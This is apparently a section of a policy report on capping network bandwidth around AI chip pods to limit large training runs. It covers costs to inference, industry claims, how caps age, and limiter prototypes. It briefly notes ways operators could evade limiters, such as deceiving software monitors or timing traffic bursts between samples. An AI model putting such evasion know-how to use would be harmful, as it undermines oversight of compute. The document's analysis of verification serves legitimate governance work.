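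| Fast pod, 1 Mb/s outside | Plain text just fits (calculated) | Chips idle about 90% of the time (calculated) | 2.4 s to send 142,000 tokens (calculated) | Same as in the row above (calculated) | Mostly blocked (calculated) | Llama needs nine times the cap (calculated) |

The DeepSeek entries describe a service in which only NVLink was slower than usual. Its network cards ran at their normal 50 GB/s, so the entries don't show how chips would perform if the cap covered every connection. The measurement for eight-chip pods comes from ordinary, uncapped servers. Everything else in the two pod rows is calculated, because the only serving tests that measured traffic at the edge used four A100s and light loads.

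Chip makers describe fast links as decisive for the cost of serving. NVIDIA's *How does accelerator interconnect technology such as NVLink InfiniBand and competing solutions* states that interconnects "dictate the economic efficiency" of running large models. As evidence, it says GPT-OSS-120B has a 15 times lower cost per token on a GB200 rack than on the Hopper generation. NVIDIA sells the chips, the links and the network equipment, so it benefits if customers believe this.

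The 15-fold figure is weak evidence about the effect of links, because the two chip generations it compares also differ in arithmetic speed, memory and number formats. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 120 billion parameters takes up about 60 GB, so it fits on a single H100 and could run without any links between chips. NVIDIA also credits new software with a fivefold reduction in cost within two months of the Blackwell launch.

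Independent evidence suggests smaller effects that vary by product. SemiAnalysis found the rack 3.87 times cheaper per token than eight-chip servers of the same generation at a demanding speed. In the Berkeley model of decode, links of 150 or 300 GB/s, slower than Hopper's 450 GB/s, were usually the best value. A regulator should expect chip makers to overstate the harm of a moderate per-chip cap, but their argument is much stronger against a cap of 1 GB/s or a limit of eight chips per pod.

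### Signs of a badly set cap, and who pays

If a per-chip cap is too low, the chips wait for one another inside every layer. The operator then either misses its speed target or runs smaller batches, which cost more per token.

If the limit at a pod's edge is too low, tokens still come quickly once an answer has started, but requests queue outside while the chips sit idle. A 72-chip pod serving DeepSeek-R1 at an average of 10,000 tokens per second per chip handles 720,000 tokens per second. A 1 Mb/s limit at the edge, at two bytes per token, reduces that to 62,500 tokens per second. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.86 per chip-hour, the chip cost per million tokens rises from about 5 cents to 60 cents.

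A pod that is too small runs short of memory, so it deletes caches early, repeats prefill and cannot form large batches. Poor provision for loading may go unnoticed until something fails, and then a rack stays out of service for hours or days.

The operator pays first and passes on what it can to its users. Slow recovery would cost small operators proportionally more. A company with 100 racks might keep five loaded as spares for 5% more, while a company with three racks that wants one spare pays a third more.

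Supervision also costs money. Scher and Thiergart note that 500 Mb/s, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to join a distributed training run. They therefore suggest measures such as putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Inspectors, cameras and repeated checks would add to the cost, and whoever runs the scheme would have to decide how much of it the operator should pay.

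A cap that is too loose causes no problems in serving, so a regulator hears complaints only when a cap is too tight. Under Sarbakysh and Moskvin's procedure, an operator can ask for a higher limit if it can demonstrate an unusual need. Because the operator has an obvious reason to exaggerate, the regulator could ask it to run the same requests with and without the limit, at the same speed target, and report tokens per second per chip. The regulator should then repeat the calculation for training before granting the request, because a series of reasonable exceptions could remove most of the protection.

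### Caps and growing models

Any limit set in fixed units soon becomes outdated. According to AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026), network bandwidth has roughly doubled every two years. Lenovo lists 20.7 TB of AI-chip memory in a GB300 rack, 54% more than in a GB200 rack. At 8 bytes per parameter, that raises the largest model one rack can train from 1.7 to 2.6 trillion parameters, even though the pod still has 72 chips. A rule that defines pods by their memory and storage would stay current longer than one that counts chips.

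Software improvements can use up the headroom even faster. NVIDIA reported that new software raised DeepSeek-R1's throughput on the same racks 2.77-fold in six months. Traffic at the edge rises in proportion to throughput, so a cap set at twice the initial need would have become too tight within those six months. While serving software improves at that rate, an annual review may be too slow for a cap with so little headroom.

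Changes in training also put pressure on the cap. If better compression halves the traffic that training needs, the cap has to fall by half to keep the same protection. If serving traffic has doubled in the meantime, no cap can both keep that protection and carry the serving traffic, so the regulator has to give up some products or some of the slowdown in training.

A limit built permanently into chips cannot be adjusted for these changes. If a per-chip cap of 150 GB/s suited Hopper, it would give Rubin chips less than a quarter of the bandwidth they would need to keep the same ratio of bandwidth to speed. The advantage of a permanent limit is that undoing it requires new chips or successful tampering.

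With Scher and Thiergart's switchable network equipment, the parties can change the cap as models grow, or remove it if large training runs become safe, but they can also leave the agreement easily. Scher and Thiergart compare this with the United States leaving the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, and conclude that a limit meant to last for decades would have to be more permanent than network equipment allows.

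Requiring several parties to approve any change to the cap could make quiet or hasty changes less likely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends this safeguard for verification tools that can also enforce rules. For a bandwidth limiter, the operator and the regulator, or two governments, might both have to sign a new setting. Joint approval would not stop a government that controls the building from replacing the equipment, but inspectors would see that happen.

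Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall in the longer term. They argue that oversight of known chips can still work then because it covers each chip individually, whereas finding hidden chips becomes impractical. Their argument about known chips doesn't hold for a pod cap used alone, because the cap doesn't limit what the chips inside a pod do together. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ operations, one 72-chip pod needs more than two years to train it. If the requirement falls to 10²⁴, the pod needs less than three months, and no limit on bandwidth at the pod's edge makes any difference.

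### Limiters built so far

The simplest limiter is software. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that an engineering team could install monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks, with no new hardware. But their prototype runs on the operator's own machines, and they describe it as trivially easy to deceive. Unlike a hard limit on speed, its monitor could also miss short bursts timed to fall between samples taken every 15 seconds, until a separate alert for total volume caught them.

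They also report that in 2026 Amodo Design built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of each tray, one of the units that slide into a rack, using data processing units (network cards with their own processors). In a GB200 rack, which has four AI chips per tray, such a card would restrict traffic to the outside network but not the NVLink connections between trays. Eighteen of these cards could therefore enforce a pod cap around the whole rack if their limits added up to that cap. For a cap of 1 Gb/s, each card's limit would be about 56 Mb/s.

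Lucid Computing suggests connecting two limiters in series, one made by each side, so that neither side has to trust the other's device. Baker and colleagues discuss network taps, which copy the traffic for analysis and would sit in similar places. They expect operators could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. They also warn that operators will probably be able to evade these external devices until research progresses substantially.

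According to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Lucid Computing plans to test its traffic limits this way.
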